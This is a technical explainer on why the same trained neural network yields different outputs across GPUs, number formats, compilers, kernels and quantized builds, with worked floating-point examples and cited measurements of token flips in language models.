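# How the same trained model behaves on different hardware, in different number formats and after quantization

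## What is certified and what runs

A trained neural network consists of a graph of arithmetic operations and a large set of numbers, called weights, that those operations use. Running it on a new input, which engineers call inference, takes millions or billions of multiplications and additions, carried out in a particular number format and order on a particular chip. Developers mostly train and test networks on servers with graphics processors (GPUs), but the finished network often runs elsewhere, such as on a phone, in a car or drone, or on another maker's server chips. To move it, engineers convert the file, usually compress it, and compile it for the new chip. Any of these steps can change the outputs. The change is usually tiny, but sometimes it is large enough to alter an answer, and then a test score or certificate obtained on the original server may not apply to the converted network.

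Suppose a team trains an image classifier on a server and tests it there. The version it tested is the reference model. An exporter writes the network out in an exchange format, a converter merges some operations and reduces the 32-bit weights to 8-bit integers, and a compiler turns the result into code for a small board. This produces a build, which is one deployable version with a fixed number format, converter and compiled code. The build runs on an inference target, meaning the hardware, software and configuration together. The team's test results are for the reference model rather than the build its customers get.

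In *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026) ran the same 4-bit files of two small language models, with matching prompts, on an Apple Mac and on a Qualcomm robotics board of the kind a drone might carry. Of 1,999 multiple-choice questions about drone missions, Qwen2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion weights) answered 56 differently on the two machines, and LFM2 2.6B (2.6 billion weights) answered 224 differently, about one in nine. The researchers reran 20 of the changed questions per model, three times on each machine, and every disagreement recurred, so random variation was not the cause. The two machines also used different runtime software, so the experiment compares whole inference targets, hardware and software together, and cannot show whether the chips caused the differences.

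### What fixes the output besides the weights

Conversion can change the graph of operations. A converter that folds two layers into one keeps the algebra but changes where the computer rounds, and a faulty converter may drop or alter a step. The number format matters too, even when it is only an intermediate step. When Michelson and colleagues converted Google's Gemma 3n to 4-bit from weights in FP16, one of two common 16-bit formats, the resulting build was broken and its scores were "not a number" on all six requests they sampled. Converting from BF16, the other 16-bit format, produced a working build with the highest accuracy of any text-generating model they tested.

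Kernels are the low-level routines that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a given chip. Most operations have several candidate kernels. TensorRT, NVIDIA's program for building inference code, times the candidates and keeps the fastest. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *Precision Control*, system noise can determine which kernel is chosen when the timings are close, so two builds of the same network typically do not give results that are identical in every bit. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for PyTorch, the most common training framework, does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms.

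Compilers legitimately reorder and merge arithmetic, but they occasionally introduce errors. InfoQ (2025) reported Anthropic's account of a latent bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. The bug corrupted the step that selects the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), even though the model's weights were correct. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Runtime settings include the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together, and the software backend. An engineer can be wrong about which settings are in use. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) set ONNX Runtime to use the XNNPACK backend on a Raspberry Pi. The program reported no error but ran everything on its default backend. They noticed only because they had logged which backend handled each run,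 and they had to discard the comparison.

Outputs can also depend on the hardware itself. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system built for repeatable inference, reports that outputs were bit-identical on different machines with the same GPU model, but that none matched between two GPU generations, NVIDIA's A100 and H100.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists what an auditor needs to recompute a language model's output exactly on NVIDIA hardware: the GPU model, the weights in their deployed format, the way the work is split across GPUs, the software versions and any custom kernels, and the batch size at every step. With all of these fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, except with a few kernels that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. In Cankaya's rough ranking, number format and quantization changed the outputs most, followed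 by the implementation of attention (the operation that relates tokens to one another), then the GPU model, then batch size and the rest.

### What a matching hash shows

Engineers often identify a model by a cryptographic hash of its weight file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes. If two hashes match, the bytes are, for all practical purposes, the same. But the weights are only one of the many inputs just listed, and the hash covers none of the others. Michelson and colleagues got 224 different answers from LFM2 using identical files.

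The hash often belongs to a different file from the one that runs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a developer's signature typically covers the full-precision weights, while many users download a compressed version made by someone else. They examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on personal computers. Of the 198 that contained such a model, none recorded the full build environment (compiler, processor type, floating-point settings) needed to redo the compression and check the result.

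A hash can also be too strict. In two of the files that Liu and Tsai rebuilt, ARM and x86 processors stored blocks of zeros as different bytes, so the hashes differed even though the weights were numerically equal.

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) argues that the certification dataset and a record of the model's architecture, hyperparameters and weights are enough to rebuild an aircraft's model and verify that it passes its tests. The argument concerns the training stage, and the paper treats inference as a separate stage of verification. On their own, these records specify the reference model but not the build that runs.

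### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fixed number of significant bits, and a power of two that places the binary point. When a result has more significant bits than the format can hold, the computer rounds it to the nearest value the format can represent. If a format keeps p significant bits, rounding turns a real number z into z(1 + ε), where |ε| is at most 2⁻ᵖ, as long as z is within the format's normal range.

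| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Largest relative rounding error | Smallest whole number that adding 1 leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 24 | about 0.000006% | 16,777,216 |
| TF32 | 8 | 11 | about 0.05% | 2,048 |
| FP16 | 5 | 11 | about 0.05% | 2,048 |
| BF16 | 8 | 8 | about 0.4% | 256 |

The significant bits include an implicit leading 1 that the format does not store. BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 bits cut off, so it covers nearly the same range with far coarser steps. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes TF32 as combining the precision of FP16 with the range of FP32.

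The last column of the table leads to the most important fact about this arithmetic. With 8 significant bits, BF16 can hold every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones. So 257 falls exactly halfway between two representable values, 256 and 258. The usual rule sends such ties to the neighbour whose last significant bit is 0, which is 256. Now add 256, 1 and 1 in two ways:

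(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

On the first line, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, but on the second, the two 1s are added together first and their sum is large enough to survive rounding. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the sum. FP32 gives 258 both ways but has the same problem at 16,777,216. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that this also happens with small numbers. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in different orders gives two different sums in BF16 but the same sum in FP32.

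Each output of a network layer is a sum of thousands of products. A kernel splits this sum into pieces that suit the chip, sums the pieces in parallel and merges the partial sums. The order of these additions, called the reduction order, may differ with another kernel, batch size or chip. Many processors can also compute a × b + c either as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as separate instructions, which round twice, and the compiler chooses between them. Both results are correct under the format's rules.

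The BF16 sum above overstates the effect of rounding in a typical matrix multiplication. Kernels that take 16-bit inputs usually keep the running total in FP32, according to the survey of current practice in *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), and round to 16 bits when they store the result. That final rounding usually removes a difference in the last digits of the FP32 total. But if two slightly different totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the stored values differ by a whole 16-bit step, and the next layer receives that larger difference.

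### Quantization

Quantization goes further and stores weights, and sometimes the values passed between layers, in fewer bits, usually as small integers. The standard scheme, which *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017) set out for 8-bit inference on phones, represents a real number x by an integer q:

x ≈ s(q − z)

Here s is the scale, the distance between neighbouring representable values, and z is the zero-point, the integer that represents exactly 0. To quantize a value x, the computer calculates q = round(x/s) + z and clips the result to the available range, which is 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers.

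With s = 0.02 and z = 50, 8-bit values cover the range from −1.0 to 4.1. To quantize 1.234, we divide by 0.02 to get 61.7, round to 62 and add 50, which gives q = 112. Converting back gives 0.02 × (112 − 50) = 1.24, an error of 0.006. The error is at most half a step, or 0.01, for any value within the range. Values outside the range are clipped, and their error has no limit. For example, 5.0 would need q = 300, so it is clipped to 255 and comes back as 4.1. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, so covering nearly the same range requires s = 0.34 and z = 3, and 1.234 comes back as 1.36.

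Engineers choose s and z by calibration, which means running sample inputs through the model and looking at the range of values that appear. A wide range avoids clipping but makes every step coarser. Two teams that calibrate the same weights on different samples can end up with different builds.

Two parties who quantize the same model with the same software and settings can still get different files. Many 4-bit formats give each small block of weights its own scale, and the converter uses floating-point arithmetic to search for the scale that reproduces the block best. Liu and Tsai compressed one FP16 file with the same release of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, compiled with default settings on an ARM machine and on an x86 machine. The files differed in three of the four compressed formats they tried. The ARM compiler had fused multiplications with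 additions, and the x86 compiler had not. Where candidate scales were nearly tied, the search therefore selected different ones on the two machines, and the converter wrote different 4-bit codes. Turning fusion off with a single compiler flag made all four pairs of files identical, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

### Flips and margins

Whether such differences matter depends largely on how close the top two scores are. Suppose a reference model scores an image 4.10 for pedestrian, 4.07 for cyclist and 0.52 for road sign. Its answer is "pedestrian", with a margin (the gap between the highest and second-highest scores) of 0.03. Another build of the same network gives 4.08, 4.09 and 0.53. No score has moved by more than 0.02, but the answer is now "cyclist". An input on which two builds give different top answers is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of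 inputs that are flips.

If the reference scores had been 6.20, 1.10 and 0.40, changes of that size could not have altered the top answer. In general, if no score moves by more than δ, the top answer can change only where the margin between the top two scores is 2δ or less, because at worst the highest score drops by δ and the second-highest rises by δ.

Language models make this kind of decision at every token. Yuan and colleagues ran one model on the same text in BF16 under two hardware and batch configurations and recorded its probabilities for the next word. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. A lead that looks comfortable in a single run is therefore weak evidence that the answer is stable.

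A flip can introduce a new mistake, correct an error of the reference model, or replace one wrong answer with another. A flip rate needs a baseline, called the noise floor, which is the flip rate between runs in which nothing under study changed. In the reruns by Michelson and colleagues, each machine reproduced its own answer scores exactly on all 40 questions tested per model, so the flips between machines were clearly above the noise floor.

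### Three standards of sameness

A build can count as "still the certified model" in at least three senses. In the strictest, its output matches the reference model's bit for bit on every test input. In a looser sense, it gives the same top answer on every input, but the scores may differ. In a still looser sense, it meets whatever requirement the reference model met, such as accuracy above a bound. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) uses the strictest and loosest of these standards for aircraft software, where European guidance calls for developers to confirm a model's performance in its target environment. The paper's highest level of replication requires strictly equal predictions, while its definition of a faithful implementation requires only that every metric that was within its bound for the trained model stays within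 it on the target.

Identical bits guarantee identical decisions, and identical decisions guarantee equal accuracy on the same inputs. Neither guarantee holds in reverse. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran one small FP32 image classifier on one board and switched only the backend, this time with the switch confirmed. All 1,000 outputs differed in their bits, agreeing on average in about 15 of the 23 stored significant bits, but no predicted label changed. The other cases in the table come from runs by Michelson and colleagues. The table's 40% and 30% bounds are illustrative.

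| Comparison | Identical bits | Identical decisions | Accuracy above the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 image classifier, one board, two backends (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra) | No | Yes | Yes, accuracy is equal |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one 4-bit file, Mac and Qualcomm board (Michelson and colleagues) | No | No, 56 flips | Yes at 40%: 41.10% and 41.05% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, FP16 and 4-bit builds on a Mac (Michelson and colleagues) | No | No | No at 30%: 36.45% and 16.45% |

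Qwen2.5 shows that individual answers can change even when accuracy stays nearly the same. An engineer could approve the board if the certification required only "at least 40% on this benchmark", but not if it covered the individual answers.

Under the loosest standard, the result also depends on where the bound is set. LFM2 scored 69.30% on the Mac and 68.30% on the board, so the property "at least 68%" holds on both, but "at least 69%" holds only on the Mac. A drop of that size could be chance (p = 0.11).

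Identical decisions on two machines are not enough to certify properties that depend on more than the top answer. Michelson and colleagues also tested H2O Lightning 4B, a model that returns a probability for each option, using the same file on both machines. The top answers agreed on 97 of 100 questions, but on 32 questions at least one option's probability differed by more than 0.01. The largest difference was 0.17. A drone that acts only when an option's probability exceeds 0.5 could therefore act on one machine and not on the other, even if the top option is the same on both.

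## Floating-point results on different accelerators

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, and GPUs and other accelerators (chips built for this kind of work) carry them out in different ways. Consider a language-model layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, serving 32 requests at once. The program calls a library to multiply a 32 × 4,096 matrix of inputs by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights. The result has 131,072 elements, each of them a sum of 4,096 products. The call fixes the matrices and the number format but leaves the order of the additions open. On a GPU, the work then goes through five steps:

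1. The library selects a kernel to suit the chip and the dimensions of the matrices.
2. The kernel divides the output into tiles, and often cuts each 4,096-term sum into segments so that more of the chip has work to do.
3. The chip's arithmetic units multiply and add within each segment.
4. The kernel adds up the partial sums from the segments.
5. The kernel rounds each total to the output format and stores it.

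Two chips can differ at any of the first four steps. The last step usually follows the same rule on both, so it mainly hides or enlarges earlier differences.

### Kernel choice and the order of the sum

Some software selects kernels by fixed rules, while other software, such as TensorRT, times them and picks the fastest. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the same timing search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. For a layer with the dimensions above, the fastest kernel on the A100 and H100 split each sum into eight segments of 512 products, while the fastest kernel on the L40S used four segments of 1,024. The three GPUs' outputs were not bit-identical.

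The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of the nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on one A100 changed the selection for one shape because two candidates were nearly tied. The outputs still matched for seven of the nine shapes. In these kernels, the order of additions within each sum depends on the number of segments and not on the tile size, which determines which outputs the chip computes together. Cooper and colleagues tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 segments on six shapes and got five different outputs for each shape.

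A common rule chooses the number of segments so that all of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), its processor blocks, stay busy. The A100, L40S and H100 in this experiment have 108, 142 and 114 SMs, and for one layer the rule gave 2, 8 and 16 segments. So even a deterministic rule can produce a different sum on each chip. NVIDIA promises identical bits from run to run in cuBLAS, its main matrix library, only within one toolkit version and on GPUs with the same architecture and number of SMs. This promise appears in a passage of the cuBLAS documentation that a user copied into *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Elsewhere in its documentation, NVIDIA warns that the same matrix function with the same inputs may give different bits on another GPU architecture.

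The shape of the matrices depends on how many requests the server is handling, so the sum can change even on a single chip. Cooper and colleagues computed one request's output alone and then in larger batches. With cuBLAS, the output's bits changed at eleven of the twelve batch sizes, for every shape and GPU tested.

Step 4 adds another source of variation, because some kernels add each partial sum to the total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which part of the chip finishes first. In the same experiments, such kernels gave 50 different results in 50 runs on 15 of 18 combinations of shape and GPU. Kernels that added the partial sums in a fixed order gave the same result every time.

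### How tensor cores add

A GPU's ordinary cores follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard specifies the exact result of each operation, so a single fused multiply-add on the same inputs produces the same bits on every chip that follows it. Tensor cores, NVIDIA's units for matrix multiplication, are much faster but do not follow the standard for the 16-bit formats common in AI.

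A tensor core adds several products at once. It multiplies the inputs exactly, then shifts the products to line up with the one that has the largest exponent. It keeps a fixed number of binary places after the point and drops the rest. Then it adds the shifted numbers and truncates the total to FP32, discarding the extra bits without rounding up. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked out these details for eleven GPU models by feeding them inputs that give different answers on different designs. The middle columns of the table give their results for FP16 and BF16 inputs with FP32 output.

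| GPU | Products added at once | Binary places kept | Result of the sum below |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 | 0.00195 |

The last column applies these rules to an example from Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is about 0.002. The largest product lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶, so with 24 binary places the smallest amount the tensor core can keep is 2¹⁵⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. It drops both copies of 0.001, and the two large products cancel, leaving 0. With 25 places the limit is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098, so the tensor core cuts each 0.001 to that value, and together they make 0.00195. An ordinary FP32 core adding from left to right gets 0.001, because it loses the first 0.001 when adding it to 65,504 but adds the second after the large numbers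 have cancelled.

The paper gives 0.0020 as the A100's result, but both the table and the paper's own tests of A100-type tensor cores imply 0. The value 0.0020 fits the H100 instead. The example also exaggerates the usual effect because it relies on two huge products cancelling exactly. In most sums, the discarded bits change only the last digits.

Khattak and Mikaitis say the design was chosen because following IEEE 754 would require extra circuitry to normalise and round after every addition, and AI workloads tend to tolerate rounding errors. There was also no standard for this kind of mixed-precision arithmetic when NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017. An industry standard now covers some of the low-precision formats, but it doesn't specify how a chip should add numbers in those formats.

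On a V100, a sum of products can depend on which factors were multiplied, even when the products are equal. If 2.25 is computed as 1.5 × 1.5, adding two further products, each equal to 2⁻²³, raises the total, but if it is computed as 1 × 2.25, adding them has no effect. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) shows that tensor cores match none of the rounding modes in IEEE 754. On two early generations, 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ gives exactly 2 because the tensor core drops the small term before it subtracts. Correct truncation would give the next number below 2.

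The gap between generations is wider for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The FP8 tensor cores of the L40S and H100 keep 13 binary places while adding, whereas those of the B200 keep 25. On the H100, the result also depends on which instruction the kernel uses, because one instruction converts the inputs to FP16 and sends them through the more precise FP16 units.

Cooper and colleagues isolated the effect of tensor-core arithmetic by holding the kernel fixed across GPUs for nine matrix shapes in TF32. The A100 and L40S gave identical outputs for all nine shapes, while the H100's outputs differed from theirs every time. This split is expected from the measurements of Khattak and Mikaitis, who found the same TF32 arithmetic in the A100 and L40S and a different version in the H100.

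These differences are systematic, so software can reproduce them. Badash and colleagues' simulators, which run on an ordinary processor, matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. Khattak and Mikaitis's final models also matched the GPUs in all their tests. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) finds that the arithmetic also differs between manufacturers. AMD's and NVIDIA's matrix units evaluate these sums in significantly different ways and accumulate error differently.

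### When FP32 means TF32

Calculations specified in FP32 may run at lower precision. From the A100's generation on, NVIDIA's tensor cores can process FP32 inputs as TF32, which uses only the first 10 of each number's 23 stored significant bits. According to PyTorch, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, may alter it in this mode. For example, 2,049 × 1 becomes 2,048.

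Whether PyTorch uses TF32 by default depends on the version and the operation. PyTorch added TF32 in version 1.7 and at first used it by default for both matrix multiplications and convolutions, the sliding-window sums in image networks. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, gives faster computation as a reason. According to *Precision and Accelerating*, a documentation page for the medical-imaging library MONAI, PyTorch has used full FP32 for matrix multiplications by default since version 1.12. Convolutions still use TF32 unless the engineer turns it off.

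An FP32 image classifier tested on a V100, which has no TF32 mode, may lose precision when deployed on an A100 with PyTorch's default settings. The A100 may round the inputs to each convolution to TF32, which drops 13 of their 24 significant bits, even though the program still stores its weights and outputs as FP32. In an example from the PyTorch 1.7 documentation, one large matrix multiplication ran about seven times as fast in TF32 as in full FP32, but its relative error was 0.0022 instead of 0.000039, about 56 times as large.

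Turning TF32 off in PyTorch may not turn it off in kernels written in Triton, a GPU programming language that has its own setting and uses TF32 by default. When Cooper and colleagues disabled TF32 in PyTorch but left Triton's setting unspecified, the results matched the TF32 results bit for bit on all nine shapes and all three GPUs. An engineer who wants to know which arithmetic ran therefore has to check the kernels as well as the framework's settings.

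### Equivalence classes and remaining precision

Much of the work on comparing whole networks across hardware builds on Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme's *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023). They ran fixed image classifiers on identical inputs, using one version of the TensorFlow training framework, on 75 hardware configurations, of which 64 used only a CPU and 11 used a GPU. They put configurations that produced identical final outputs into the same equivalence class and found as many as 26 classes, depending on the model.

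The number of classes does not measure how far apart the classes are, so Schlögl and colleagues also defined remaining precision, the number of stored significant bits that two results share before the first bit that differs. In FP32 it ranges from 0 to 23. For example, 1.5 and 1.5 + 2⁻¹⁰ share their first nine stored bits, so their remaining precision is 9. The remaining precision of a list of outputs is the lowest value for any element. The figure of about 15 bits that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra reported for two backends on an ARM board is this measure averaged over 1,000 images.

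A drawback of this definition is that two nearly equal numbers on either side of a power of two can have a remaining precision of 0. For example, the stored bits begin with zeros just above 0.5 and are all ones just below it. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the difference is large, and the actual difference should be checked.

On CPUs, the main cause of differing results was the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A 256-bit instruction handles eight FP32 numbers and a 512-bit one handles sixteen, so a kernel using the wider instruction typically keeps more partial sums and adds the terms in a different order. On two-core cloud machines with nine generations of Intel and AMD processors, one classifier's outputs fell into five groups, which corresponded to the processors' vector features.

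With more cores, the chips fell into fewer classes of identical results, with only three at 16 cores. Each core's share of the work became too small for the wide instructions, so newer Intel chips that had differed began to give identical results. Two cloud machines with the same processor can therefore produce different outputs if they have different numbers of cores.

On GPUs, TensorFlow chose among different convolution methods by timing each candidate once, before the first inference. Some methods turn the convolution into a matrix multiplication. Others, such as the Winograd method, first transform the numbers to reduce the number of multiplications, so they round at different points. On one NVIDIA P100, 33 runs of the same classifier on the same input used six different sequences of methods and produced four different outputs. A comparison of two GPUs therefore needs repeated runs on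 each as a baseline.

Later layers can enlarge, shrink or remove a difference. In one 60-layer classifier, the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, tended to increase the remaining precision, and one convolution merged two classes that had separated earlier. The number of classes also varied with the number format. On one set of CPU machines, the same classifier gave three classes in FP16, nine in FP32 and four in 64-bit floating point. FP16 gave fewer classes than FP32 because its coarse rounding hides many small differences, not because FP16 is more accurate.

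The differences rarely changed the labels of natural images, so test accuracy did not reveal them. They can still change the label of an input near a decision boundary. Conference slides by Schlögl and colleagues show an image that two Intel processors label "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it "coat" at 0.49999996. An attacker can search for such inputs. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) also shows how to amplify small differences between vendors' math libraries.

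The equivalence classes are stable enough to identify hardware. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise a GPU from a known model's outputs, with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. The classifiers could not distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation and have similar numbers of tensor cores. The outputs of these two GPUs fell into one equivalence class, so changing the GPU model does not always change the output bits.

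### One vendor library on three GPUs

Whole-network tests mix many operations, so Cooper and colleagues also measured single matrix multiplications. They generated inputs and weights for seven test cases, which covered small and large batches and some awkward dimensions. An A100, an L40S and an H100 each received bit-identical data and ran the same software versions, with cuBLAS doing the multiplication in full FP32.

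No case gave identical output on all three GPUs.

| GPUs compared | Cases with different output, of 7 |
|---|---|
| A100 and L40S | 7 |
| A100 and H100 | 4 |
| H100 and L40S | 5 |

When two outputs differed, 88% to 99% of their elements were different. The largest difference in each case was between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale, roughly 800 to 14,000 times smaller than the largest relative error from rounding a single number to BF16. Differences of this size rarely change a language model's next token, and the next section examines when they do.

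These multiplications ran on the GPUs' ordinary FP32 cores, where each operation has a specified result, so the differences come from the order of the additions. The same seven cases matched on every GPU when the researchers used their own kernels, which fix that order. The researchers attributed any cuBLAS matches between two GPUs to the library happening to select the same kernel for both.

The pattern is almost the reverse of the one for tensor cores. The A100 and L40S always matched in the TF32 test, where the kernel was fixed, but never matched here. Which GPUs are numerically closest therefore depends on the operation, the format and the kernels in use.

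### Larger discrepancies between vendors

In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for bigger differences across a wider range of hardware. They collected about 4,000 real models, recombined pieces of them into 100,000 artificial ones, and ran these with random inputs on five accelerators: an NVIDIA H200, an AMD MI300X, an Intel Max 1100, a Huawei Ascend 910B and an Apple Mac with an M4 Pro chip. For the 87,840 models that ran successfully on all five, they compared the other four accelerators' outputs with NVIDIA's.

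| Accelerator | Models with output different from NVIDIA's |
|---|---|
| AMD | 0.2% |
| Intel | 0.4% |
| Huawei | 5.1% |
| Mac | 14.1% |

They counted two values a and b as different only if

|a − b| > 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|.

For values near 1, this tolerance allows a gap of 0.0006, more than 100 times the largest relative difference in the cuBLAS test. The comparison therefore does not detect most ordinary rounding differences. On AMD, 0.2% of models exceeded the tolerance, but the other 99.8% did not necessarily give identical bits.

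The rates also do not estimate how often a real product would fail. The models are artificial, many of their operations were altered on purpose, and random inputs can trigger conditions that a trained network rarely encounters. The Mac figure also conflicts with a later count in the paper. If 14.1% of the models gave different output on the Mac, at most about 75,500 could have been consistent on every platform, but the paper reports 77,291. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

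Wen and colleagues examined a sample of the discrepancies by hand and found four kinds of cause, though they did not report how common each was.

The first was faulty operations. They found 13 on the Huawei platform and 11 on the Mac. For example, padding should add elements around the edge of an array and leave the rest alone. On the Mac, padding above a certain size (65,536 elements for a one-dimensional array) overwrote existing data with corrupted values.

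The second was the treatment of infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the value that marks an invalid result. Some numerically unstable inputs produced NaN on NVIDIA but infinity on AMD and Intel. On the Mac, operations that should only have rearranged an array sometimes turned NaN into zero, which could hide an earlier error.

The third was instruction scheduling. One operation writes values to positions listed in an index. When the index listed the same position twice, 10,000 runs on NVIDIA all gave the same result, but 10,000 runs on AMD gave three different results.

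The fourth was undefined behaviour, where no rule specifies the result. Dividing a positive integer by zero gave 4,294,967,295 on NVIDIA, 0 on the Mac, and the original number plus one on AMD.

On the Mac and Huawei platforms, about 1.1% of the models also gave different results after compilation than in PyTorch's default mode. Most of these involved large numerical changes, which suggests errors in the vendors' compilers.

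### Rounding, undefined behaviour and faults

A team that finds a difference between two chips has to know what kind it is, because the remedies are not the same.

| Kind of difference | Example | Has either chip made an error? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | FP32 sums on an A100 and an L40S | No | Set a tolerance and check inputs with small margins, or fix the order of addition |
| Precision setting | TF32 on one chip and FP32 on the other | No | Set the precision explicitly, record it, and repeat the tests if it has changed |
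| Undefined behaviour | Integer division by zero | No | Change the model or block the inputs that cause it |
| Fault | Padding that corrupts data | Yes | Replace or repair the operation and repeat the tests |

A standard error bound helps to recognise rounding. If an ordinary FP32 core adds K products in any order, the result differs from the exact sum by at most about

K × 2⁻²⁴ × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p_K|),

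where p₁ to p_K are the products. For the 4,096-term sums at the start of this section, the limit is about 0.00024 times the total size of the products. Two correct kernels can differ by at most twice that, and they usually differ by far less because many of the rounding errors cancel. A larger gap needs another explanation, such as TF32 or a fault. A smaller gap is consistent with rounding but does not prove it, since a fault can also have a small effect. Tensor cores need a looser bound because they truncate.

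This test works only for one operation with identical inputs. In a complete network, a harmless difference in an early layer can grow or push a value across a threshold, so that the final output looks like the result of a fault. Wen and colleagues therefore went back through each inconsistent model, layer by layer, to find the first operation whose output diverged. An engineer can then run that operation alone on both chips and compare each result with a 64-bit calculation. If both results are within the rounding bound, the order of addition is enough to explain the difference. If only one is, the engineer can check the kernel and precision setting of the chip whose result is outside the bound.

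A tolerance can account for rounding differences, but not for the other cases. Widening the tolerance until the Mac's padding operation passes would leave the corrupted data in place. Keeping the order of addition the same would not determine what division by zero should return.

Sometimes a model has a bug that one platform doesn't report. On NVIDIA and Intel hardware, some of the artificial models stopped with an error because they tried to read beyond the end of an array. AMD's platform reported about 1,700 fewer of these errors. Many of the models that failed elsewhere ran to completion there and returned output that could look correct. A team that tested only on AMD could therefore have missed a bug that the same test on NVIDIA would have exposed.

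## How rounding differences change the answers of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, at each step calculating a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving program converts the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Under greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score. The last digits of the scores depend on the chip, the kernels and the batch size, so when two tokens are nearly tied, changing any of these can change which token is picked. The same prompt can therefore produce different text, although engineers often expect identical text because greedy decoding involves no random draw.

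### When the top token can change

As the first section showed, if no score moves by more than d, the top token can change only where the margin is 2d or less. Even there it may not change, because a flip depends on how far the difference between two scores moves. For example, if rounding raises both scores by the same amount, the margin stays the same.

The margin between two tokens' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, so it can be calculated from published probabilities. In the BF16 example from Yuan and colleagues in the first section, "know" led "have" by 0.125 in one run, and the two were almost exactly tied in the other. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one logit would explain the change. FP16 numbers in the same range are 0.016 apart.

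Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) give an example with a larger shift in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*. They ran Qwen2.5 7B with the same weights on three systems and asked it whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup (England did not).

| Serving program, attention software, GPU | Yes | No | Lead of "no" in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, FlashAttention, A100 | 37.75% | 62.24% | 0.50 |
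| SGLang, FlashInfer, H100 | 49.99% | 49.99% | 0 |
| TensorRT-LLM, FlashInfer, H100 | 56.22% | 43.78% | −0.25 |

The lead changed by 0.75 between the first and last rows, so at least one of the two logits changed by 0.375 or more. The rows differ in hardware and software, so we cannot tell which component caused the change. But such changes are repeatable. With greedy decoding, Wimbauer and colleagues could identify the serving program, attention software and GPU type of 30 systems without error from the text of the answers alone, using as few as 113 chosen prompts.

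Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) gives direct evidence for the margin condition. It compares two ways one server can compute the same text (described below under cached prefixes) and counts flips by margin size for a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 7B.

| Margin in logits | Token positions | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 33 | 14 | 42% |
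| 0.1 to 0.3 | 90 | 22 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 246 | 20 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 629 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 8,038 | 0 | 0% |

89% of positions had a margin above 3, and none of those flipped. The 1.5% with a margin below 0.3 accounted for 41 of the 65 flips.

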